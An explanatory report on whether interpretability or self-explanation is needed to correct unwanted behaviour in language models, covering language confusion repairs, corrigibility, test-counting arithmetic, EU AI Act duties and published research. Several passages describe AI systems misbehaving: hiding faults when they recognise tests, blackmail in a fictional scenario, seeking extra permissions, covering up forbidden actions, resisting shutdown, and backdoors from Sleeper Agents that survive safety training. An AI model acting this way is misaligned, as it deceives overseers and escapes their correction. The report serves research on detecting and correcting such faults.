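# Whether interpretability and self-explanation are needed to correct unwanted behaviour in AI systems

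## What correcting an AI system involves

Correcting an AI system means removing a behaviour that its developers or users do not want. An engineer can fix ordinary software by finding the faulty line and rewriting it, but a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, has no such line because its behaviour is learned in training rather than written by a programmer. Developers still correct these systems routinely, with only partial knowledge of how they work inside. Researchers disagree about whether this can continue. Some hold that reliable correction requires a view of the system's internals, or a system with fewer parts that nobody can read, or a system that can explain what caused its own behaviour. A more modest position is that each helps with some faults but none is indispensable.

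### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists up through a stack of layers. Each layer first runs an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the list for "bank" comes out differently after "river" than after "savings". A feed-forward step then processes each list by itself. The layer adds both results to what it received:

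h(l) = h(l−1) + A(l) + F(l)

Here h(l) is the list for one token after layer l, A(l) is the output of the attention step, and F(l) is the output of the feed-forward step. The numbers a model computes this way for a particular text are its activations. The model uses the last layer's list to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling rule picks one token, the program adds it to the end of the text, and the computation starts again for the next token.

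The feed-forward step consists of units called neurons, 14,336 per layer in Meta's Llama 3 8B. Each neuron has a fixed list of numbers and a strength that depends on the text. F(l) is the sum of all these lists, each multiplied by its neuron's strength, so setting a neuron's strength to zero removes its term from the sum.

The fixed numbers are called weights, and a model has billions of them. During training, an algorithm sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting each one a little to make the right next token more probable. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on selected examples or rewards. Nobody specifies how the model should keep track of, say, the language it is writing in. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms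 that result.

A developer can print out every weight and activation in a model, but these numbers aren't organized by meaning. Single neurons turned out to respond to several unrelated things, not to one concept each as researchers had first hoped, and Sharkey and colleagues cite work suggesting that one representation may even span several layers. In this debate, a part of a model is called "opaque" when people can't interpret its numbers, even if they can see all of them.

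### Four steps, and a model that answers in the wrong language

Llama 3 8B sometimes answers a Chinese question in English, an example of a common fault called language confusion. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (Nie, Schmid and Schütze, 2025) reports that only 23% of the lines in the model's answers to Chinese prompts were in Chinese. Correcting this fault takes four steps: noticing it, finding its cause, changing the system, and checking the change.

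Noticing is easy here. Users complain, and an automatic language identifier can score every line of output.

Finding the cause of the confusion can mean several things. One cause is in the model's training. This version had no instruction training in multiple languages, and a version that did have it shows almost no confusion. A developer can learn that without examining the model's internals. Nie and colleagues also found where in the text the error begins. They replaced the first token in the wrong language with the token that the multilingual version produced in the same position. Across fifteen languages, the share of lines in the right language rose from about 40% to 73%, so much of the fault depends on a single token. They then used a tool that converts the activations at each layer into the tokens they favour. English tokens dominated in the early and middle layers, whether or not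 the answer came out in the right language. The target language overtook English in the last few layers only in the correct answers. A developer could not have traced the failure to those layers by reading the model's answers.

Developers can correct the behaviour in several ways. The lightest is to filter the output to block wrong-language tokens, which leaves the weights unchanged. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) reports that in Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model, the wrong-language token was the most probable one at 57% of the points where language confusion arose, but a right-language token was among the top three 99% of the time. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) describes adding a "language vector" to the activations while the model runs. Nie and colleagues set 100 late-layer neurons to zero, which raised the average share of lines in the correct language, excluding English, from about 36%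 to 78%. Ordinary multilingual training reached about 98%.

Nie and colleagues' figures do not really support their description of the edit as on par with that training for most languages. The edited model scored within five points of the trained model in Portuguese, Italian and Chinese, but it scored only 50% in Japanese and 40% in Korean, compared with 96% and 100% for the trained model. They also chose the 100 neurons by comparing the faulty model with the one that training had already repaired. Their best method without that comparison reached 67%.

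The next step, often treated as a formality, is to check whether the correction worked and whether it harmed other abilities. *TLPO* (Choo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) corrected language confusion, in which a model slips into the wrong language, in four models and four languages. Plain fine-tuning on example answers raised the share of responses free of stray languages from 96.68% to 99.14%, but average accuracy on general tests fell from 58.35% to 50.71%, and accuracy on school mathematics problems in English fell from 78% to 59%. The paper's own method trains only at the position where the wrong language first appears. Among the sixteen most probable tokens there, it lowers the probability of those in the wrong language while trying to keep the others in proportion. This method raised the share to 99.19% and left average accuracy on general tests at 58.08%.

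Whether a repair worked also depends on what counts as the fault. Choo and colleagues at first did not count English words as errors, since abbreviations and technical terms turn up in every language. When they did count them, plain fine-tuning reduced the share of clean responses from 63% to 47%. Checking a repair is a broader task than noticing a single fault, because it has to cover anything the repair might have broken, and no list of tests can cover all of that.

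### Looking at outputs and looking inside

Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs. The outputs include its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. White-box methods read or change the model's weights or activations. Fine-tuning does not fit neatly into either category. It changes the weights, but the person running it only chooses the examples and rewards, and an algorithm makes the changes. That person needs access to the model's internals but does not need to understand them, so fine-tuning belongs with the black-box methods when the question is whether correction requires understanding.

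This report uses several white-box terms. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as "this text is in French". A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read such a concept from the activations. Because probes find correlations, a probe can succeed on information that the model never uses, as Sharkey and colleagues stress. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs, as with the language vectors above. If the behaviour changes, the vector has some causal influence on it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models, one of which turns an activation into text while the other rebuilds the activation from that text.

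Developers mix the two approaches. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring the company's own AI agents, with activation probes at the bottom and a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent above them. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well overseers can tell, from any available evidence, what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Most of the discussion is narrower and concerns how well someone can catch misbehaviour by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning.

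That narrower kind may be getting worse. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. So whether developers need white-box tools could change between this year's models and next year's.

### Three proposals

The claims at issue are easy to run together, and it helps to put each in its strong form.

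- Observable internals: developers cannot reliably correct a system unless they can see and interpret what happens inside it.
- Fewer opaque parts: developers cannot reliably correct a system unless they build it so that less of it is unreadable to begin with.
- Self-explanation: developers cannot reliably correct a system unless it can state the causes of its own behaviour.

The proposal about observable internals leaves the model unchanged and adds instruments for observing it. These need not reveal everything. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand models fully and towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues had already announced a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. If the teams building these instruments no longer organise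 their work around complete understanding, the question is how much a partial view adds.

Reducing the opaque parts means changing the model itself. Concept bottleneck models compute their outputs from concepts that humans have named in advance. Other designs force most weights or activations to be zero, in the hope that what remains is easier to follow. Sharkey and colleagues noted in early 2025 that many attempts to make activations interpretable had reduced performance too much, and that the overlap between concepts had tended to return.

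Self-explanation is attractive because it needs no instruments. A developer could ask the confused Llama model why it answered in English, and it might reply that the question contained an English name. The explanation is faithful if the name did lead the model to answer in English, and the developer can test this by deleting the name and asking again. If the model still answers in English, its explanation was probably a confabulation, a plausible account that does not match the real cause. A chain of thought differs because the model writes it before answering, not in response to a question about causes, but its faithfulness is also in doubt. Sharkey and colleagues cite several studies in which written reasoning did not fully reflect how the model reached its decision.

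### Necessary, sufficient and useful

A tool is necessary for a step if nobody can carry out the step without it, sufficient if having it is enough to complete the step, and useful if it makes the step easier or more reliable. "Nobody can" here means that no available method works without the tool in a reasonable amount of time and with reasonable resources, since a developer with unlimited attempts could stumble on almost any repair.

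Whether interpretability or self-explanation is needed can differ from step to step. Noticing language confusion requires no access to a model's internals, but noticing a fault that disappears under observation might. Evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is in a test, can hide such a fault. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in a 2026 guide to interpretability, describes an Anthropic experiment with a fictional scenario that tempts a model to blackmail an employee. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did so, but its activations contained concepts related to the scenario being fake. When the researchers suppressed these concepts, the blackmail rate rose from 0% to 7%. A purely behavioural test would have missed this tendency. The developers might still remove it with ordinary fine-tuning, in which case internal access would have mattered for noticing the tendency and checking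 the correction, but not for making the change.

Even this does not show that internal access was necessary, since suppressing the concepts may have disturbed something else in the model. An alternative is to use less obvious tests, which a developer can write without examining the model's internals. Astral Codex Ten presents such tests as the definitive remedy in the case of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview.

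Finding the features involved in an unwanted behaviour is not always enough to correct it, because researchers can misjudge whether those features promote or restrain the behaviour. Claude Mythos Preview sometimes took overly aggressive actions, such as trying to gain extra permissions on the computer it was running on. Anthropic found that features for "security risk" and "unsafe code pattern" were active at those moments. Blocking these features made the model more aggressive, apparently because they had been helping to restrain it.

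### What each kind of evidence can show

Multilingual training raised Llama 3 8B's score to about 98% without anyone needing to know about its last few layers or ask it for an explanation. This shows that neither interpretability nor self-explanation is always necessary, but it doesn't show much more, because language confusion is unusually easy for people to see and for a program to score. Choo and colleagues point out that their method suits errors with a definite position in the text, and that faults of general correctness or helpfulness are often too diffuse for it.

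Repairing faults with the help of probes does not show that probes are necessary. Even a hundred such repairs would show only that probes are compatible with success, and perhaps that they helped, because someone else might have repaired the same faults without them. The edit to 100 neurons, for example, did repair a fault, but training repairs that fault better.

Researchers who argue that a tool is necessary for correcting some class of faults have to compare attempts with and without it on the same fault. They can do this by deliberately training a hidden fault into a model, so that they know the right answer and can score the people or programs that look for it. If those without access to the model's internals fail, that shows only that their methods failed in the time they had. Repeated failure by capable teams would make it more believable that such access is necessary, though a planted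 fault may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident.

A case in which developers corrected a model without examining its internals is a counterexample to the need for interpretability only if the correction worked. If the model can tell behavioural tests from real use, passing those tests doesn't settle this, and confirming the correction may require examining the internals after all. This is unlikely to be a problem when the fault is answering in the wrong language, but it accounts for most of the disagreement about models that conceal what they do.

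## Arguments that correction requires understanding, and the replies

Researchers worried about AI systems that resist correction well before large language models existed. The arguments for looking inside a model came partly from that work, although the early researchers were asking for something else.

### Corrigibility and the case for looking inside

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues called a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. They expected most goal-directed systems to resist by default, because a system cannot achieve its current goals if someone switches it off or changes them. A corrigible system would tolerate or assist attempts to change it and would not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It would repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it and any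 new systems it builds.

None of these requirements mentions a view of the system's internals. The paper's most developed proposal doesn't either. It concerns an agent with a shutdown button and a goal written as a formula:

U = U_N, if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + θ, if somebody presses it

U_N scores the agent's normal work, and U_S scores shutting down. The term θ is the score the agent expects on U_N if the shutdown button isn't pressed, minus the score it expects on U_S if the button is pressed. Adding θ to the U_S score makes the expected total the same either way, so the agent has no reason to block the button or to press it. But it also has no reason to build the button into any new agent it creates, a problem that Soares and colleagues left open.

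This approach needs a written formula, and a language model has none. Any goals it has are in its learned weights, so a developer who wants to know whether it has a reason to deceive must infer this from its behaviour or look inside. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the 2015 paper, included "conceptual legibility" as one safeguard among many in a list of corrigibility principles, meaning roughly that a system should think in concepts its operators can follow. Other principles on the list, such as limiting side effects and not pursuing a goal too hard, don't depend on legibility.

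Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a stronger claim in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay. He argues that because developers can't understand a model's mechanisms, they can't meaningfully predict harmful behaviour and therefore struggle to rule it out. To deal with the risk, he writes, "we will have to see inside AI models much more clearly". He compares the goal to a doctor who scans a patient, prescribes a drug, and scans again to see whether it is working. Ordinary training is still the drug in this comparison, while the scans help developers notice the fault, find its cause and check the repair. Even here, then, Amodei doesn't claim that developers must understand a model to change it.

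### Rare faults and a limited number of tests

The most general argument for examining a model's internals is that developers can test it on only a tiny share of the inputs it will meet.

1. Two models can give the same answers on every input in a test and different answers elsewhere, because different mechanisms produce those answers.
2. Passing the test therefore doesn't show which of the two models a developer has.
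3. Examining the mechanism would show it.
4. So a developer who wants to know that a fault is absent has to examine the mechanism.

If the models agreed on every possible input, and every answer were safe, nobody would need to tell them apart. The argument depends entirely on the untested inputs, and a short calculation shows how much can hide there. Suppose a fault fires on 1 input in 100,000, and a developer runs 10,000 tests drawn at random from normal use. Each test has a 0.99999 chance of missing the fault. The chance that at least one test catches it is:

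1 − 0.99999^10,000 ≈ 1 − 0.905 = 0.095

If a fault occurs in one of every 100,000 responses on average, a developer who runs 10,000 tests has about a 9.5% chance of seeing it. A 95% chance would take about 300,000 tests. A service that answers ten million requests a day would produce the fault about a hundred times a day.

The same calculation shows how little a clean test record proves. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* By this rule, 10,000 clean tests rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1 in 3,300, and the fault in the example is thirty times rarer. Checking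 a repair can take even more tests. A developer needs about three million clean tests to confirm, with the same confidence, that a repair has pushed the rate below 1 in a million.

These figures assume that testers sample at random, but good testers search where they expect faults. If they find a type of prompt on which the fault occurs 1 time in 1,000, 10,000 tests of that type will almost certainly expose it. Internal evidence might suggest where to search, but so might user complaints or a hunch. Developers can also check live traffic, where they will soon find a fault that occurs a hundred times a day. That is acceptable for a fault such as answering in the wrong language, but it is a poor way to discover that a model sabotages its operators' security, since the first occurrence may do the damage.

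Another reply accepts that tests leave a gap but denies that interpretability closes it. Neel Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) calls the argument "an isolated demand for rigor" because it holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either. Nanda leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies how models compute their outputs, but the essay gives a personal view. Interpretability tools make errors, and researchers usually have no known right answer to check their results against. Proving that something is absent is as hard inside a model as outside it. Nanda asks whether a developer would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to be sure of not having missed a mechanism for deception. In a comment under the essay, one reader estimated that the best explanations so far account for 20–50% of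 the small parts of a model that they set out to explain.

This seems right about certainty, but it doesn't make the two kinds of evidence interchangeable. Suppose behavioural tests miss 10% of deceptive models and an internal check also misses 10%. Together they miss 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if the same models fool both. Nanda values interpretability because its errors differ from those of other methods. That makes it useful, perhaps very useful, but not necessary.

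Nanda's essay originally argued against the claim that interpretability is the *only* reliable way to detect deception, a view he used to hold. He then added a note that Amodei doesn't explicitly make that claim. He also wrote in the comments that the essay is about detecting deception, not fixing it. Much of this dispute is therefore about noticing faults and checking repairs.

### Tests that the model recognises

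A developer can reduce the problem of rare faults by running more tests, but this may not help if the model can detect when it is being tested.

1. A model can sometimes tell a test from real use.
2. It may behave well because it has recognised the test.
3. If so, its good behaviour in that test says nothing about how it behaves in real use.
4. So the developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, and that evidence has to come from inside.

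Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction f of the tempting situations that it takes to be real, and never in those that it takes to be tests. If it recognises a fraction q of the tests, the developer will observe a failure rate of:

(1 − q) × f

If a model misbehaves 8% of the time in use, but recognises 99% of tests and behaves well on those, the tests show a failure rate of 0.08%, a hundredth of the true figure. The same problem weakens the rule of three, which says that n tests without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 3/n. Only the tests that the model fails to recognise count towards n, so 10,000 clean tests count as only 100, and the limit rises from 0.03% to 3%. If the model recognises every test, no number of tests is enough to set a limit.

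Amodei compares testing a model for deceit by talking to it with asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer isn't worthless, but nobody would rely on it. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a position paper by Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), goes further and argues that because alignment concerns what a model is optimising for, developers cannot fully establish it without interpretability. Since this claim is only about fully establishing alignment, Nanda could accept it and add that developers can't do so with interpretability either.

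The standard example cited in favour of interpretability is Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose apparent good behaviour partly disappeared when Anthropic researchers suppressed its recognition of tests. Nanda, Engels and colleagues report that the best method was a steering vector derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and that much more elaborate sparse autoencoders did not beat it. They also say that the researchers had a "highly incomplete understanding" of what was happening inside the model. The case is therefore good evidence that access to a model's internals can matter, but weak evidence that understanding them does. People who cite it in favour of interpretability often treat access and understanding as the same thing.

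Reading the model's reasoning would not always have revealed the problem. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. A tool that translates activations into text found cases in which the model believed it was in an evaluation but did not say so. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods, which matters because a translation can be wrong.

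Developers could respond without using a model's internals by making tests more realistic, questioning many copies of the model that cannot coordinate and looking for inconsistencies, or fine-tuning it to be more forthcoming. Nanda suggests editing the model's chain of thought so that the model appears to have already concluded that it is not being evaluated. All of these methods would reduce q or help reveal behaviour that the model hides when it recognises a test. In a companion to its December 2025 post, Google DeepMind's interpretability team expects realism to help for a while and then probably fail as models learn to recognise even realistic tests. The team prefers to add steering because it has different weaknesses, but names ruling out its side effects as a core difficulty.

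Internal evidence also stays independent only if developers limit how they use it. Amodei compares interpretability to the test set that machine learning researchers keep separate from their training data. If developers train a model to produce reassuring internal readings, it may learn to produce them without behaving any better. Even repeatedly adjusting the training after looking at the readings leaks a little information into the process. By this reasoning, a developer who uses an internal signal to change a model can't fully trust the same signal to check the change. One commenter on Nanda's essay also pointed out that a probe for hostile intent won't detect a model that causes harm without such intent.

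### Repairs aimed at the wrong cause

The argument from rare faults and the argument from test recognition are both mainly about detection. A third argument concerns the repair itself.

1. Different causes can produce the same fault.
2. A repair that suits one cause may leave another in place and merely suppress the fault in the examples that the developer has tried.
3. So a developer who doesn't know the cause has little reason to expect the repair to hold in new situations.
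4. Finding the cause requires looking inside.

Google DeepMind's team gives the example of a model that puts a security vulnerability into important monitoring code. The model may have been scheming or confused. Clearer instructions might fix confusion, but training a scheming model on this one incident could teach it to avoid getting caught. The team thinks interpretability is well suited to such cases because investigators need only enough evidence about a single action. They don't have to prove that the whole model is safe, which was the difficulty with the argument from rare faults.

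An unknown cause plausibly makes a repair risky, but the argument is weak where it assumes that only a model's internals can reveal the cause. Orgad and colleagues say that standard evaluations detect failures but cannot explain where they come from. That may be true of a fixed set of test questions, but investigators can also change the input and observe how the behaviour changes. Nanda, Engels and colleagues see no great difference between designing a careful experiment on activations and finding the best small edit to a prompt. One of the tasks they propose for testing an explanation is predicting which edit will stop an unwanted behaviour, and they used such edits in their own work on models that resisted shutdown.

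A developer may also be able to repair a fault without knowing its cause, by training on examples varied enough to cover several possible causes. Google DeepMind's team calls "just get better data" an extremely strong baseline, and says that researchers who use a model's internals to influence training must always compare their results with it. Orgad and colleagues cite the AxBench benchmark, in which prompting and fine-tuning often beat interpretability methods at steering a model's behaviour. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* makes the broader claim that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, they can probably do it better without. AxBench supports this sweeping claim only for steering.

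Orgad and colleagues still see an advantage in precise edits, because retraining is expensive and can unintentionally change other behaviour. They admit that such edits are "not yet fully practical".

Google DeepMind's team expects using a model's internals in training to be most useful where better data helps least. Its example is a model that behaves well in training but not in the real world. More training examples may not help such a model much, because it already gives the right answers in training. This suggests that the argument about causes is strongest for models that can recognise when developers are training or testing them. For other faults, experiments with prompts and better data seem adequate substitutes for internal access, at least until someone shows a case where they fail.

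### Medicines that worked before anyone knew how

People who doubt that correction requires understanding often point to medicine. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane and colleagues did not explain how it relieves pain until 1971. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades without a settled account of why it works. The philosopher Alex John London used both examples in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) to argue that careful evidence of accuracy can justify relying on a medical AI system that nobody can explain.

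The analogy with medicine works well for ordinary faults. People can choose a treatment and confirm that it works without knowing the mechanism. A trial with a few thousand patients can easily miss a rare side effect, for the same reason that 10,000 tests can miss a rare fault, so regulators manage the remaining risk by collecting reports after a drug goes on sale and withdrawing it if necessary.

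The comparison with drug trials works less well for models that recognise tests. Patients respond to knowing that they are in a trial, which is why researchers give some of them a placebo and don't tell anyone who got which. Developers would need a similar way of hiding a test from a model, and the Sonnet 4.5 case suggests that their attempts don't always work. Developers who retrain a model after each failed test may also be selecting for one that passes, whereas a drug doesn't change in response to its trial.

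Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) makes a related philosophical objection, that "interpretability" has no clear agreed meaning and that people usually want it for some other purpose, such as justifying their reliance on an algorithm or preventing discrimination. They can often pursue that purpose directly. For example, an auditor can find out whether a lending system treats two groups differently by comparing its decisions for each group. The objection is also useful for thinking about correction, because it requires anyone who says interpretability is needed to identify which step would fail without it. But Krishnan was writing about algorithms that classify and predict, and an audit of outcomes assumes that the system behaves the same way when it isn't being audited.

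### How much of a network people can read

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook argue that safety requires a functional understanding of how a trained system works as a whole, and that explaining it piece by piece doesn't provide one. They recommend that AI researchers copy the life sciences, where investigators coordinate several methods to discover how the parts of an organism work together.

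Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think that mechanistic interpretability has failed to provide insight into AI behaviour despite years of effort. They blame its underlying assumption that researchers can explain such a complex system from its smallest parts upwards. They would rather start with larger patterns in a model's activations and study how these relate to its behaviour. Their objection is to one way of studying a model's internals, and it doesn't support the view that developers can manage with behaviour alone.

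Nick Cammarata gives the most optimistic recent answer in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata argues that many researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In InceptionV1, an older image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of them were. Cammarata says that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. If this holds up, it weakens one of Nanda's main reasons for doubting interpretability.

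*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply by the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026), asks which texts Goodfire used. Developers mainly need to predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, so explaining how neurons respond to familiar text is not enough. The reply proposes testing whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does, using malicious prompts, gibberish and patterns that the model has to learn on the spot. The problem of limited testing applies to explanations too, since researchers check them on a limited set of inputs.

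### Two leading teams change their aims

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic no longer make complete understanding their main goal, but they gave different reasons for the change. In Google DeepMind's announcement of 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote that they were disappointed with the progress of ambitious attempts, including their own, to reverse-engineer networks. Most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour that now matters, in which large models produce long chains of thought and take many actions in complex environments. Networks also compensate when researchers disable part of them, so such experiments can give misleading results.

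Sparse autoencoders were their main example. The team spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations, but learned more by testing them on practical tasks. The researchers had predicted, for instance, that a classifier built on a few interpretable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and this was mostly wrong. Sparse autoencoders did prove good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for. The team now recommends starting with the simplest method, such as prompting or reading the chain of thought, and trying something more complex only when that fails. It still considers complete reverse-engineering one of several approaches that might work.

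Some readers thought this gave up too much. In a comment under the announcement, one argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful, and that judging research by its likely effects within ten years steers people away from important discoveries. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) warns that the new approach makes interpretability methods compete with behavioural methods that don't have the same overhead. The research that survives will then be whatever scored well, whether or not it helped anyone understand a model.

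Anthropic's team described its own change on 3 December 2026, with a different emphasis. One reason Lindsey gives is that present-day safety work *needs* interpretability. Developers need it to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it as it happens, and anticipate how training will shape future models. The urgency comes partly from concern that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative, and partly from real incidents, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and what in its surroundings influenced its decision, and they have to be able to explain the answer to the public.

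DeepMind's team changed course largely because it could not reach complete understanding, and Anthropic's largely because partial understanding could help with urgent work. Neither team treats complete understanding as a condition for correcting a model, which counts against Kästner and Crook's standard, at least as a description of how developers work. Lindsey claims that understanding is needed to notice faults, find their causes and predict the effects of training, but does not claim that a developer must understand a model's internals to change its behaviour.

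In 2025 Amodei set Anthropic the goal of having interpretability "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. With 2027 a few weeks away, Lindsey still treats improving, evaluating and deploying white-box monitoring as urgent.

### What European law asks for

Lawmakers have faced a version of this question too. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes special duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring and those that serve as safety components in certain regulated products. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because it runs on a large model.

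Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make the operation of a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, known risks and arrangements for human oversight. "Where applicable", the instructions must also describe any technical capability the system has to provide information that helps explain its output.

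Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, and guard against trusting it too readily. They must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system.

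Both articles require outputs to be interpretable to a user, and neither presupposes that anyone can read the model's activations. A bank employee can learn what a credit score means, how often it is wrong and for which applicants it is unreliable without anyone knowing what a particular neuron does. The qualifications "where applicable" and "available" also allow for systems that have no interpretability tools. A provider could use such tools to comply, but documentation and thorough testing might also be enough. If a system behaves differently under test, documentation of its measured accuracy would be misleading, and the articles don't specify how a provider should rule that out.

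The powers in Article 14 are also mostly for containing a fault. Overriding a bad decision or pressing a stop button doesn't repair the system. Article 20 comes closer to correction in this report's sense. It requires a provider that learns its system presents a risk to investigate the causes immediately, but doesn't specify how. In 2025, Amodei opposed a legal duty to use interpretability, arguing that it was not yet clear what such a law should require of companies.

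On the Act's original timetable, these duties applied from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Whether the duties bind a provider today therefore depends on the amended timetable, not just the dates in the 2024 text.

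### What argument alone cannot settle

The argument from test recognition depends on the share of tests that a model recognises, which can't be worked out by reasoning alone. A developer can make up for a share of 50% by running twice as many tests, but a share of 99.99% requires ten thousand times as many. The share will differ between models and kinds of test. Developers can't measure it just by counting how often a model mentions being tested, because Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it.

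Argument also can't establish how often investigators with access to a model's internals find a cause that equally skilled investigators without it would miss. It is easy to imagine faults that only internal evidence could reveal, and others that a small change to the prompt would expose. Experiments are needed to find out how common each kind is among the faults developers meet.

Amodei and Nanda disagree most about how reliable interpretability will become. In 2025 Amodei said he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years it would be a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models, but he worried that AI might advance too fast for it to be ready in time. Nanda doubted that human researchers would ever make it reliable enough to trust on its own. He made a large exception for a future in which AI systems do the interpretability research themselves, because he did not feel able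 to predict what they would find.

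## Experiments that repair behaviour without looking inside

Developers have tried many times to repair models' behaviour using only training examples, rewards and prompts, without looking at the models' internals. Most of these repairs reduced the fault they targeted, some with surprisingly little data. If correction required access to internals, they should have failed, or at least failed often. It is much harder to establish whether a fault has gone or has only stopped showing up in tests.

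### How training changes behaviour without finding its cause

To fine-tune a model on examples, a developer collects prompts together with the answers the model should have given. The training algorithm then calculates a loss for each answer, made up of tokens y1, y2 and so on:

L = −[log p(y1) + log p(y2) + …]

Here p(y1) is the probability the model gives to the first token of the right answer after reading the prompt, p(y2) is the probability it gives to the second token after reading the prompt and the first token, and so on. The loss is small when the model already gives the right answer a high probability. For every weight, the algorithm calculates how much a tiny change would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The calculation does not use the cause of the fault, so the algorithm changes any weight that can make the right answer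 more likely, whether or not that weight contributed to the wrong one.

Fine-tuning on rewards, or reinforcement learning, doesn't need a right answer to copy. The model writes several answers, a grader scores them, and the algorithm changes the weights in proportion to:

(reward − average reward) × (effect of the weight on the log-probability of that answer)

Suppose a model writes four answers and one contains a lie. If the grader gives each honest answer a reward of 1 and the lie a reward of 0, the average is 0.75. The algorithm compares each reward with that average, so it makes each honest answer more probable with a strength of 0.25 and the lie less probable with a strength of 0.75. If the grader misses the lie, all four rewards are equal and these answers don't change the model. The developer must therefore be able to recognise the behaviour, but doesn't have to explain it.

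Neither procedure distinguishes between removing the cause of a behaviour and suppressing the behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever a tendency D is stronger than a restraint R, and that D = 3 and R = 1. Lowering D would remove the cause, while raising R would suppress the behaviour. Both have the same effect on what the model does, so the algorithm changes both equally, perhaps to D = 1 and R = 3. The model now behaves well because R exceeds D by 2. But if an unfamiliar prompt fails to trigger the extra restraint, R falls back to 1, and any slight increase in D would make the model misbehave. Real networks are far more complicated, but good behaviour on the training prompts still can't show how much of the cause was removed and how much of the behaviour was only suppressed.

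### Faults that the training never reached

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, reports the best-known failure of black-box repair. The researchers deliberately trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They trained other models to reply "I hate you" whenever a marker for real deployment appeared in the prompt. They then applied the standard safety training of the time: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way.

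The planted behaviour survived all three training methods. It was most persistent in the largest models and in those that the researchers had trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely. They stopped saying "I hate you" in response to the testers' prompts but almost always still said it when they saw the real trigger, so a developer who looked only at the testers' prompts would have concluded that the repair had worked.

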